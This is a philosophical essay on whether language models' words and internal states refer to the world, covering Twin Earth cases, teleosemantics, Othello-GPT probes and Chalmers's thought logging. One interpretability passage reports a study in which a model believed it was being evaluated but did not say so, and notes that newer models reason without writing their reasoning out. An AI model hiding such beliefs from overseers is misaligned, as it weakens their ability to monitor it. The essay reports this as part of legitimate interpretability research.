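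Their case is stronger for words that depend on context. Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, so "Malik is quite tall" is true if we compare him with other boys his age and false if we compare him with people in general. The history of the word "tall" does not determine which comparison is meant. A user's question often does, but when it doesn't, there may be no fact about what the model's sentence means.

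Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that copies words at random from human texts. Each word it copies can refer, just as a photocopied word can. But if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would be an accident, like words that the wind had formed in sand. They suggest that language models are different because the intelligibility of their output depends on the intelligibility of their training text. A model trained on gibberish, for example, would produce gibberish. So even a sentence that nobody has written before can have *derivative* meaning, inherited from what people wrote.

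### Names that a model invents

Derivative meaning can't easily explain new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person, and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if the model invented the name, nobody in the training text had used it for Robespierre, so the name could not have inherited that reference.

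They also propose a harder case, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it and describes it using those names. Even the things the names stand for are new. This is awkward for Koch too, because training is supposed to secure reference by making the model continue earlier uses of a name, and a new name has none.

If models have no attitudes of their own, the reference of "Marion Starlight" must come from some human being's attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and find problems with each:

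- **People who gave feedback in training.** Models that have not had this kind of training can probably invent names too.
- **The model's creators.** This has the odd consequence that the same model's names refer if one team built it but not if another did.
- **The user who wrote the prompt.** A program that strings words together at random might produce the same prompt by chance, and the model's new name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
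- **The reader.** Suppose a species of frog evolved to make a sound like the English word "rain" only on nights before it rained. A listener could learn about the weather from the frog, but its croak would not be a word.

The objection about the user is the least convincing. By their own account, a string of words produced by a random program is not a meaningful sentence, so nobody has asked the model to name anyone. It is then hard to be sure what the model's answer would mean. With an ordinary prompt, the user's request may be much of the reason the model's answer refers to anyone.

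Lederman and Mahowald think there is a simpler explanation if models have attitudes. On the standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular thing, and perhaps the model intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. This fits *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation must make accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and the predictions must be easy to work out. For example, if we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may say that Lu teaches students and reads French. We could in principle explain this using the millions of numbers inside the model, but it is much easier to say that the model believes what we told it.

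Interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or any particular internal structure. If it is true, it also supports the claim that some computation is enough for a mind, because systems that run the same program respond to their inputs in the same way. But not all interpretationists would accept that claim. Davidson, whom Lederman and Mahowald cite as an interpretationist, denied that Swampman had thoughts even though Swampman behaved exactly like Davidson.

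The names that models invent are some evidence that models have attitudes, though not strong evidence, because we could try to explain them without attitudes in two ways. We could look for a theory on which a name can acquire a reference without anyone intending it to. Or we could accept that most of what a model writes has derivative meaning, but deny that its invented names refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the second option, though it means treating text that looks fully meaningful as partly meaningless.

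### Six positions, and the question of deference

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions and adds his own. One of the five, from Patrick Butlin's *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), is that a language model's words can refer only if it is a chatbot, because chatbots learn about the world from the people they talk to. Piantadosi and Hill attribute to models what the table calls "meaning from other words".

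| Position | Meaning from other words? | Reference? | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Searle, Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill, Baggio and Murphy |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure resembles that of the world | Søgaard in earlier work |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, through the history of its words | Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, Lederman and Mahowald |
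| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots | Butlin |
| 6 | Yes | Yes, through both internal structure and history | Søgaard |

Søgaard suspects that people who hold the first position would accept the second if pressed, since models do very well on tests of which words are synonyms and which sentences follow from others. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are an exception, because they deny that even a model's "and" means anything.

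One of Butlin's conditions for sharing a concept is deference to experts. If a system learns that experts do not apply a concept to certain things, it must be disposed to stop doing so itself, as Burge's patient did when his doctor corrected him about arthritis. Søgaard replies that every language model meets this condition during training, provided that the people who wrote its training text count as experts. That seems too generous, because training pushes a model towards whatever people commonly write. A popular mistake about arthritis could affect the model more than a medical textbook would. To defer to experts, the model would have to give their usage extra weight.

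Whether a language model defers to experts is a question for experiments, but Søgaard supports his reply only by argument, and neither Koch nor Mandelkern and Linzen report any experiments on deference. Researchers could teach a model to misapply an unfamiliar term, then have either an expert or a layperson correct it, and see whether the expert's correction had more effect. They would also need to include mistaken corrections from laypeople, because a model that agrees with everyone who corrects it isn't deferring to experts.

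### Identical models with different histories

Søgaard's main objection to Butlin is about a model that already converses so well that chatbot training doesn't change it. The model before this training and the chatbot after it are then identical, yet on Butlin's view only the chatbot understands language. Søgaard finds it absurd that, if people shared copies of both online, some copies would understand language and others would not, even though nobody could find any difference between them.

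An externalist has to accept some results of this kind. Suppose someone on Earth trained a model on everything written in English by 1750, and someone on Twin Earth did the same. The texts could match letter for letter. If the two models also started with the same random settings, they would end up identical. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, "water" would refer to H2O in the first model's output and to XYZ in the second's. It is harder to believe, as Butlin's view implies, that such a small difference in history could decide whether a model's words refer at all.

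Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar case against Lederman and Mahowald. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and point out that a model trained on its texts could be identical to one trained on ours. They infer that models are not sensitive to intelligibility. But both communities understand their own texts, so the texts are intelligible in both cases. The example shows that a model's internal workings do not determine *which* meanings its words have, as an externalist would expect.

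Søgaard also argues that requiring only the right history is too permissive. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same connection to its training text as a good model, and it would be strange to say that it understood the text. Putnam requires speakers to know enough of a word's stereotype. If a model must also draw roughly the right inferences from a word, the bad model fails and the good one may pass. The two identical models would both pass, but which liquid each model's "water" referred to would still depend on which planet its training text came from.

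## What a language model's internal states are about

Even if a language model's words refer to things, its internal states might not represent anything, just as nothing inside a photocopier represents Peano when it copies a page about him. A model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training adjusts the *weights*, which normally stay the same while people use the model. The model calculates *activations* from its weights and a particular text. When someone types "The water is cold", the model turns each token into a vector, and each layer calculates new vectors from the previous ones. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

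Consider again the two identical models trained on matching texts from before 1750, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth. Since their weights are the same, their activations are the same too whenever users type the same sentences. Call the pattern of activation that both models produce for "water" the *water state*. It might represent:

- H2O in the Earth model and XYZ in the Twin Earth model
- any clear, drinkable liquid, in both models
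- only facts about the word "water", such as which words tend to follow it, in both models

Only on the first answer do the models run the same computation while their states have different contents.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where looking up one string of symbols only leads to others. Language models calculate with vectors rather than symbols, so Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call the models' version the *vector grounding problem*. Their 2026 paper of that name argues that some models already overcome it.

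Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation to another, and the same is true of connecting a word to other words or to a database. What matters is *referential grounding*, a connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Drawing on teleosemantics, they give two conditions for it:

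1. The state carries information about the thing.
2. Learning or some other kind of selection favoured the state because it carried that information.

They don't claim that a model with such states understands or believes anything. When they described their view in a blog post, one reader objected that it would also apply to a simple industrial controller, whose states engineers choose because they guide successful behaviour. They could probably accept this implication, since they think even very simple systems can have states with content.

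A text-only model meets the first condition indirectly, because people on Earth drank, spilled and boiled H2O, and this shaped what they wrote. Similarly, most people have never come across enriched uranium and can think about it only because others have told them about it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the difficulty that we often talk about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. But the water state could carry information about what water is generally like, because people would have written different things if water had burned or tasted of vinegar.

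### Training a model to be accurate

The second condition is harder to meet, because the main stage of training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Chatbot developers usually add a further stage, called *fine-tuning*. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's simplified example, judges choose from each pair of answers the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Training then changes the weights to make the better answers more likely. This process preserves some internal states because they help the model give true answers, and which answers are true depends on the world. Such a state can still represent the world incorrectly.

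Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a marginal procedure, made the difference between having content and having none, since it isn't what makes language models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and impressiveness are separate matters, because many simple animals have states with content.

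This seems right, but a more serious worry is that the judges reward what they *believe* to be true. If they share a popular mistake, fine-tuning will favour it. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) accepts that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that models' connection to the world is only derived from that of human raters. According to Cojocariu, teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals, whose ancestors had to find food and escape danger, whereas training selects a language model for producing adequate language.

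Dretske's theory of learning faced a similar problem, because Dretske could not use a teacher's thoughts to explain how a child's thoughts first get their content. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't need to explain how content first arises, because they say that a model's states get their content partly from people whose states already have content. Cojocariu is right that a frog's states don't get their content this way, but that doesn't show that the model's states have none.

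It is less clear that fine-tuning gives the two water states different contents. Suppose judges who know no chemistry fine-tune both models, rewarding the answer "Water puts out fires" on each planet. H2O makes the answer true on Earth, and XYZ does on Twin Earth. If a state represents whatever made it useful, as on Millikan's theory, the water states represent different liquids. But no judge could tell the liquids apart, so training responded only to properties they share. On a theory like Neander's, both states might then represent any clear, drinkable liquid, just as the frog represents something small, dark and moving. Whether the twin models differ in content depends on exactly which content each state has, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions don't settle that. They consider worries about it misguided, because they want a theory that helps to explain how systems work.

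### What a model learned from lists of moves

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough by itself in some limited domains. There are usually far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their main evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own.

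Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello games written as lists of moves like "C5". They gave it no information about the rules or the board. After it had trained on 20 million computer-generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A model trained without any games that began with C5 still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so Othello-GPT had not simply memorised games.

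The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict what is on each square from the model's activations. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, but about 26% wrong when applied to an untrained model.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why linear probes had done badly. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes trained to detect this instead were 99.6% accurate, up from 75%.

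A probe can find information that the model never uses, so both teams changed the activations partway through the calculation to make one square appear to hold a different disc or none. They compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed counted as an error.

| Change to the activations | Average errors after the change | Average errors without it |
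|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: one disc changes colour | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Li and colleagues: the same, on boards that legal play could never produce | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Nanda and colleagues: one disc changes sides | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Nanda and colleagues: one disc disappears | 0.02 | 2.73 |

So the model uses its information about the board. But from about the middle of the game, it often works out all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it works out the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has simpler methods for the endgame, when few squares are empty. But changing the board information late in the game still changes its predictions.

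Later studies have mostly confirmed these findings. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes work that found linear board representations even in single-layer models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven different language models learned the board's layout. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that in models trained on chess games, linear probes likewise succeed only if they distinguish "mine" from "yours".

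However, Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?* that someone who knew which player had placed each disc, but ignored the discs that later moves turned over, could still get 80% of squares right. That is better than the linear probe for black and white, so that probe's score is no evidence that the model keeps track of the board. The probe for "mine" and "yours" does much better, with 99% accuracy against 81% for someone who ignored the turned discs.

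Goldstein and Levinstein also cite board representations in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), where they argue that language models can meet the requirements of teleosemantics. The experiments make it plausible that training favoured these states because they carry information about the board. However, the moves completely determine the board, whereas nothing written in 1750 determines whether water is H2O or XYZ. Another community might use the same notation for a war game in which the squares are islands and the discs are garrisons that change sides. A model trained on that community's records would have the same internal states as Othello-GPT. The experiments therefore show that a model can recover a hidden structure from text, but if several things share that structure, they don't show which one the model's states are about.

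### The world or the text

Williams considers a similar question about real places. Relations among some of a model's states correspond to relations among things in the world, just as distances on a map correspond to distances between towns. For example, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a linear probe can estimate a place's coordinates from a model's activations. But patterns in text also correspond to the world, perhaps because people tend to mention neighbouring towns together. The model might be using only the correspondence between its states and the text, in which case the correspondence between its states and the world would be a side effect.

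Garg's test rules out one simple version of this worry. The letters in a place's name predict 61% of the variation in coordinates around the world, but the probes account for most of the rest. For places within New York City, however, the probes do little or no better than the letters. The test also doesn't rule out that the model relies on which names occur together in its training text.

Williams proposes a more direct experiment, which uses cases where the facts differ from the most common word associations in text. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could change a model's activations to match either the real capitals or these word associations more closely, and see which change improves its performance. Better performance means more probable answers if the model learned only to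 predict text, and truer answers if developers also fine-tuned it for accuracy.

In one partial test that Williams discusses, researchers pushed two models' activations away from those that matched a city's real location, and the models got worse at naming its country. But the researchers didn't try the alternative based on word associations. They also measured success by whether the answers were true, although both models had learned only to predict text.

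Even a clear result from Williams's experiment would not settle what the twin models' states represent. The experiment could show that the water state represents a liquid and not just a word, but it would give the same result on both planets.

### Identical weights with different histories

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models with identical weights can differ in content, even on one planet. They imagine a model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained chatbot. Like Swampman, it has no history of learning, so they say its states represent nothing. They also imagine a model that has only learned to predict text but ends up with the same weights as a fine-tuned chatbot. Its states have whatever content text prediction can provide but lack the content the chatbot's states got from fine-tuning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that theories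 that rely only on evolutionary history struggle with language models, since models did not evolve. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this problem by counting training as selection.

Suppose someone takes the Earth model to Twin Earth and people there start using it without training it further. Williams describes a similar case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard and nobody retrains the model. The answer "Warsaw" is now a failure if the model's task is to give true answers, but still a success if its task is to predict what people write.

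Suppose a user on Twin Earth tells the Earth model that there is water in her cellar. The resulting activations carry information about XYZ, because XYZ caused her to write the message. But if training favoured the water state for carrying information about H2O, the state still represents H2O. The model then misrepresents the XYZ in the cellar as H2O, much as the frog misrepresents a pellet, although its advice about pumps may still be good.

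If people on Twin Earth fine-tuned the model for long enough, the water state would presumably come to represent XYZ. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that even a brief period of learning would begin to give content to a model that had none. Strangely, the fine-tuning might not change any weights, because judges on Twin Earth would approve of the same answers as judges on Earth. The state itself would then stay the same, but its content would change because the state now persists for a different reason.

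The content of the model's states might begin to change even without fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that when a prompt contains examples of a task, the model may select activations that suit the task as it answers. If that counts as selection, a long conversation on Twin Earth could affect what some of the model's states represent.

### Solving the problem or avoiding it

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models don't solve the grounding problem but circumvent it, by using texts that people have already connected to the world. They compare two ways of answering a question. Someone can read reliable texts and interpret them, or she can prompt a model and interpret its output. If *h* is her situation, including what she knows and wants to find out, the model's output is sound when:

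P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

P_AI(h) is the set of propositions she gets from the output, and P_human(h) is the set that a suitably idealised person could get from the texts. A hallucination is a proposition in the first set but not the second. Because this framework measures a model against what people have written, not directly against the world, a hallucination may happen to be true, and a proposition in both sets may be false if the texts are wrong.

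The framework can't show that a model's states lack content of their own, because it introduces meaning only when the user interprets the output. Coelho Mollo and Millière would also reply that they are asking whether a model's states have content, not whether the model got that content without help. Most people's thoughts about uranium also depend on other people, but those thoughts are still about uranium.

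Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes a position between these. Rhee thinks models may have a derivative kind of reference, but it is misleading to imagine each word hooking onto one thing. A person refers to Paris through a *referential profile*, which includes descriptions, memories, inferences and ways of correcting mistakes. A model has no memories of Paris, but such profiles leave traces in language, and training turns these traces into relations between numbers. The relations are spread over many weights, and the context determines which of them affect the activations, so the model can distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas.

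This helps to explain how a model uses a word, which a causal chain alone doesn't. But the twin models would have exactly the same profile for "water", so the profile can't determine which liquid the word refers to. Rhee accepts that a word's history connects it to what it refers to, and here that history would have to determine the liquid.

The table applies the main views to the Earth model. Floridi and colleagues don't discuss Twin Earth, but the last row seems to follow from what they say.

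| What gives the water state its content | On Earth | Just after the move to Twin Earth | After long fine-tuning there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in text | Facts about the word | Facts about the word | Facts about the word |
| Properties that training could respond to | Any clear, drinkable liquid | Any clear, drinkable liquid | Any clear, drinkable liquid |
| Whatever made the state useful in training | H2O | H2O | XYZ |
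| Only the user's interpretation of the output | H2O, for users on Earth | XYZ, for users on Twin Earth | XYZ, for users on Twin Earth |

### Which part of a system has the content

Many AI systems now combine a language model with other parts, such as cameras, memory or tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding senses or a body to a model doesn't by itself change what its states represent. In a robot called SayCan, for example, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out. The robot's successes and failures don't change the model's weights, so the model's states still represent only what they did before.

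The case is different if training rewards the model for what the robot achieves, as in some recent systems that learn to turn images and instructions into movements. This would also partly answer Cojocariu, because success would then depend on whether the cup is on the shelf, not only on whether people approve of some words.

In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what has content in a system with many parts. It could be the original model, the temporary state of the whole system, a part that makes plans, or a process that uses tools over time. They suggest that different parts might get their contents from different histories. They also allow that some contents may be alien to us, because training could favour states that group things in ways no human concept does. The water state might then represent something that no one on either planet has a word for.

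Suppose the Earth model is used in an assistant on Twin Earth that manages a tank of XYZ. A locally made sensor measures the level, and the model saves a note, "The water is low." The next day, it reads the note and orders more. If we assign content to each part separately, the sensor's reading is about XYZ, but the model's water state may still be about H2O, and it is unclear which liquid the note is about.

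Now suppose the developers replace the Earth model overnight with its Twin Earth duplicate, which reads the note and orders XYZ. If the note was about H2O, the new model has misunderstood it, which is hard to believe when the assistant works exactly as before. It seems better to say that the note is about XYZ because of its role in keeping the tank full, whichever model wrote it. But then a system can have a state about XYZ even though its only language model has never had one.

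## What examining a model's internals can show about its beliefs

Developers can record every weight and activation of a language model, whereas nobody can record everything that happens in a brain. If they did this for the Earth model and its Twin Earth duplicate, the two records would match exactly, even if one model's water state was about H2O and the other's was about XYZ. A complete record of a model's computation therefore might not be enough to determine what it believes. This is a problem for *interpretability*, the attempt to explain what AI systems are doing in terms people can understand.

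### Logging a system's thoughts

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) proposes *thought logging* as a long-term goal. A thought logger would take a description of an AI system's computation and list the system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

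A list of active concepts wouldn't show what a system believes. If a log showed only that *kill* and *humans* were both active, we wouldn't know whether the system was thinking of killing people or of sparing them. Even a complete proposition could be something the system believes or something it wants to bring about. Many current tools find only concepts. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to read out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. Chalmers discusses a method that goes further, using separate probes to find names, countries and which of them belong together. It can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, but only because researchers decided in advance to look for facts of that kind.

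The project is a version of one that David Lewis described in 1974. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Chalmers starts instead from a system's computational facts, which for a neural network include its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, "plus relevant environmental facts". He needs the environmental facts because even the twin models' training histories match when described only as sequences of text. The description must also include where the text came from.

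Chalmers lets the log include attitudes in a very undemanding sense, to avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70.

### Information and use

Getting from computational facts to attitudes requires a theory of content. Chalmers thinks we don't yet have a complete one, but that most theories rely on one or both of two guides:

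- **Information** concerns what brings a state about. A state represents cats if it correlates with cats under the relevant conditions, such as those of training.
- **Use** concerns what a state brings about. A state represents cats if it leads to processing and behaviour directed at cats.

Explaining what a state represents by the information it carries works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts like addition or democracy. Explaining it by how the state is used works better for those concepts, but often leaves it unclear exactly what the state represents.

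Sometimes the inputs that trigger a pattern of activation and the pattern's effect on the output both suggest the same content. Researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that occurred especially when the model received text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When they amplified the pattern, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The match isn't perfect, since other bridges can also trigger the pattern.

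A well-known experiment on the Eiffel Tower, by contrast, relies almost wholly on use. As Chalmers describes it, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) gave a language model called GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then did three things:

1. They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answered "Paris".
2. They restored the original activations in different layers to see which brought the answer back. Apart from the activations just before the output, those in a certain middle layer mattered most.
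3. They altered that layer so that the model tended to answer "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower.

The advice about flights suggests that the researchers had changed something like a belief, not just one sentence. But the change was fragile, since the altered model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower" when given "Rome has a tower called". The method also seems to respond to words rather than concepts, since it treats "cheese" and "fromage" separately.

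Even a perfect edit would not show which tower the model's states were about, because the researchers measured only how those states affected the model's output. If Twin Earth had its own "Eiffel Tower" in its own "Paris", the same edit to a duplicate model there would produce the same advice.

Probes rely on information instead. A probe can be the same in different surroundings, even though researchers have to know what is true in the world to train it. If researchers on Earth and Twin Earth trained probes on matching examples that they each labelled "water", the probes would be identical. The labels would mean different things only because the researchers spoke different languages.

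Cappelen and Dever (2025) make a related objection in *Going Whole Hog*. Suppose researchers work out which image activates a certain neuron most strongly, see that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the neuron detects snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers called it a snout. Something about the system has to make the neuron's activity about snouts. A causal connection to snouts might do this, but finding the image doesn't establish one. Similarly, if neurons arranged in the shape of Argentina fired whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

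Cappelen and Dever also argue that a mental process can be present even if nobody can find it inside the system. They imagine a speaker who produces sentences by shortcuts and a linguist who corrects her when necessary. On their view, she follows the linguist's rules even though nothing in her head applies them. A model might likewise reason by a rule of logic that no probe could find. This claim is harder to accept than externalism about content. The corrections explain why her sentences fit the rules, but one could still say that she conforms to them without following them.

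### Three ways to allow for surroundings

Chalmers accepts that if externalism is true, an AI system's attitudes probably depend on its environment as well as its computation. He suggests three ways a thought logger could allow for this.

The logger could take facts about the environment as an additional input. Chalmers admits that it isn't obvious in advance how to specify these facts, and that some may be unknown. In 1750, nobody could have told the logger which compound was in the lakes. Developers today usually know much more about a model's surroundings, but they would also need to know which facts matter. If someone moves the Earth model to Twin Earth, the logger should still record "H2O" if training fixes content, but "XYZ" if present surroundings do. Two researchers who agreed about all the facts could therefore produce different logs.

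Alternatively, the log could include only narrow content. Chalmers thinks that all mental states have narrow content, and that this content may be enough for many interpretability purposes. This seems right for predicting what a model will write, since the twin models will write the same things. But the log would no longer specify which things the model's thoughts are about, so we couldn't always tell from it whether those thoughts are true. If two identical assistants manage two tanks and each has the thought "this tank is low", an engineer could not tell from the narrow contents alone which tank to check.

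This option also requires a boundary between the inside and outside of the system. Cappelen and Dever (2024) point out in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that this boundary is unclear for AI. For example, a system may regularly look things up in a database, which may or may not count as part of the system. If the database counts as part of the system, two systems with the same network but different databases are not internal duplicates, and their narrow contents could differ.

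Chalmers's remaining suggestion is that the logger use environmental facts where it has them and fairly narrow descriptions where it does not, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". He thinks this would usually lose little explanatory power. But it can give the wrong result for a system that has moved. The clear liquid around the Earth model is now XYZ, although its water state may still be about H2O. "Here" is also hard to interpret for a model that runs in several countries at once.

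A better description might be "the clear liquid that the writers of the training text called 'water'". For the Earth model, this picks out H2O wherever the model is run. But using this description attributes to the model a thought about its training text, which it may never have had. The description would identify what the state refers to without capturing how the model represents it.

### Descriptions written by a copy of the model

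*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for describing a model's activations in words. The researchers train one copy of the model to turn an activation into a written description, and another to turn the description back into an activation. The training rewards the pair when the final activation matches the original. It doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, but they become more informative as training goes on. When the researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which, as they put it, the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

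*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve and test methods that inspect activations directly.

If researchers used a copy of each twin model to describe that model's activations, and used the same method for both, the descriptions would match word for word. Both might read "The model is thinking about water." If a word's history fixes its reference, the copy of the Earth model presumably uses "water" for H2O and the copy of the Twin Earth model uses it for XYZ, so each description would be right about the model it came from, even though the method uses no facts about either planet. People report their own thoughts in a similar way. In 1750, Oscar could truly say that he believed water was wet without knowing what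 water was made of.

The reader still needs to know something about the surroundings. Someone on Earth who read the Twin Earth description would naturally misread "water" as meaning H2O. Lewis wanted to know Karl's beliefs both in Karl's words and in ours. At best, this method gives us a model's beliefs in the model's own words, and we have to know where those words came from to translate them into ours.

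### Contents with no human equivalent

Translation is possible only if our language can express what the model represents. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published 2021), Cappelen and Dever use externalist theories to explain how people and AI systems could share concepts. Philosophers designed these theories for human beings, so Cappelen and Dever try to generalize them. For instance, if what a speaker means depends on her intentions and an AI system has none, its programmers' intentions might determine what it means.

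In their later paper, Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that AI systems have contents we cannot express. Suppose people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and picks out a factor that is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. This might be an unknown disease, and then we could name it. But it might not fit any of our categories, so that we wouldn't know what kind of thing to look for.

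An AI system's way of representing things could differ from ours by more than a missing word. In this case, the system still sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't, as we do with predicates like "is ill". But a system that designed its own kind of map might represent places without anything like names or predicates.

There is weak evidence that models have contents unfamiliar to us. *Going Whole Hog* discusses a 2023 study in which researchers used GPT-4 to describe what activated the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. One neuron seemed connected with certainty, because phrases like "beyond a shadow of a doubt" activated it, although "police" did too. Another seemed connected with truth, skin or sun. GPT-4 described only a small fraction of the neurons well. Cappelen and Dever think some of the others might represent things for which we have no concepts, but they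 accept that GPT-4's failure to describe them well doesn't show this. A neuron could also be hard to describe because it responds to several familiar things.

They suggest two ways to handle a content we cannot express. We could find the closest content of our own, as we do when we describe a painting in words, or we could acquire the new content by deferring to the system. They imagine introducing the word "gloobish" for whatever property the system detects when its red light flashes. If "gloobish" is just short for that description, we have learned very little. We want the word to mean the property itself, just as Putnam's word "elm" meant elms even though he couldn't recognise one.

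People may not be able to defer to an AI system in this way. Cappelen and Dever note that deferring to someone may involve respecting her as a person who knows more about the subject, and an AI system may not know anything. But externalists already allow a word's reference to depend on samples, which don't know anything either. If the system reliably picks out things with some shared nature, we could use those things as samples of gloobish things, much as Oscar used the liquid in his glass. This wouldn't help with a map that represents things in an entirely different way.

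### Whether there is only one correct log

A conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), raises an objection to thought logging that would remain even if we knew all the relevant facts. W. V. Quine and Davidson argued that incompatible interpretations of a person can fit all the evidence equally well. If the same is true of AI systems, there may be no unique set of beliefs and goals for a logger to discover, and its log will depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

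Two pairs of attitudes would explain why the chess program moves its queen. We could say that it wants to win and believes that the move will win, or that it wants to lose and believes that the move will lose.

The externalist thinks that there is a fact about whether the water state represents H2O or XYZ, but that the record of the computation doesn't contain it. The abstract's objection is instead that there may be no such fact, inside the system or outside it.

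The objection is strongest against theories on which a system has whatever attitudes best make sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. The abstract concludes that we should either give up such theories or justify stricter constraints on interpretation. Chalmers can appeal to the information a state carries as well as to how the system uses it. If the state that leads to the queen move correlates with winning positions, that favours interpreting the program as believing the move will win.

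Adding the surroundings to the record can distinguish the Earth model's water state from its duplicate's. But whatever carries information about water also carries information about oxygen, so adding the surroundings doesn't by itself determine which of the many things that reliably occur together on Earth the state is about.
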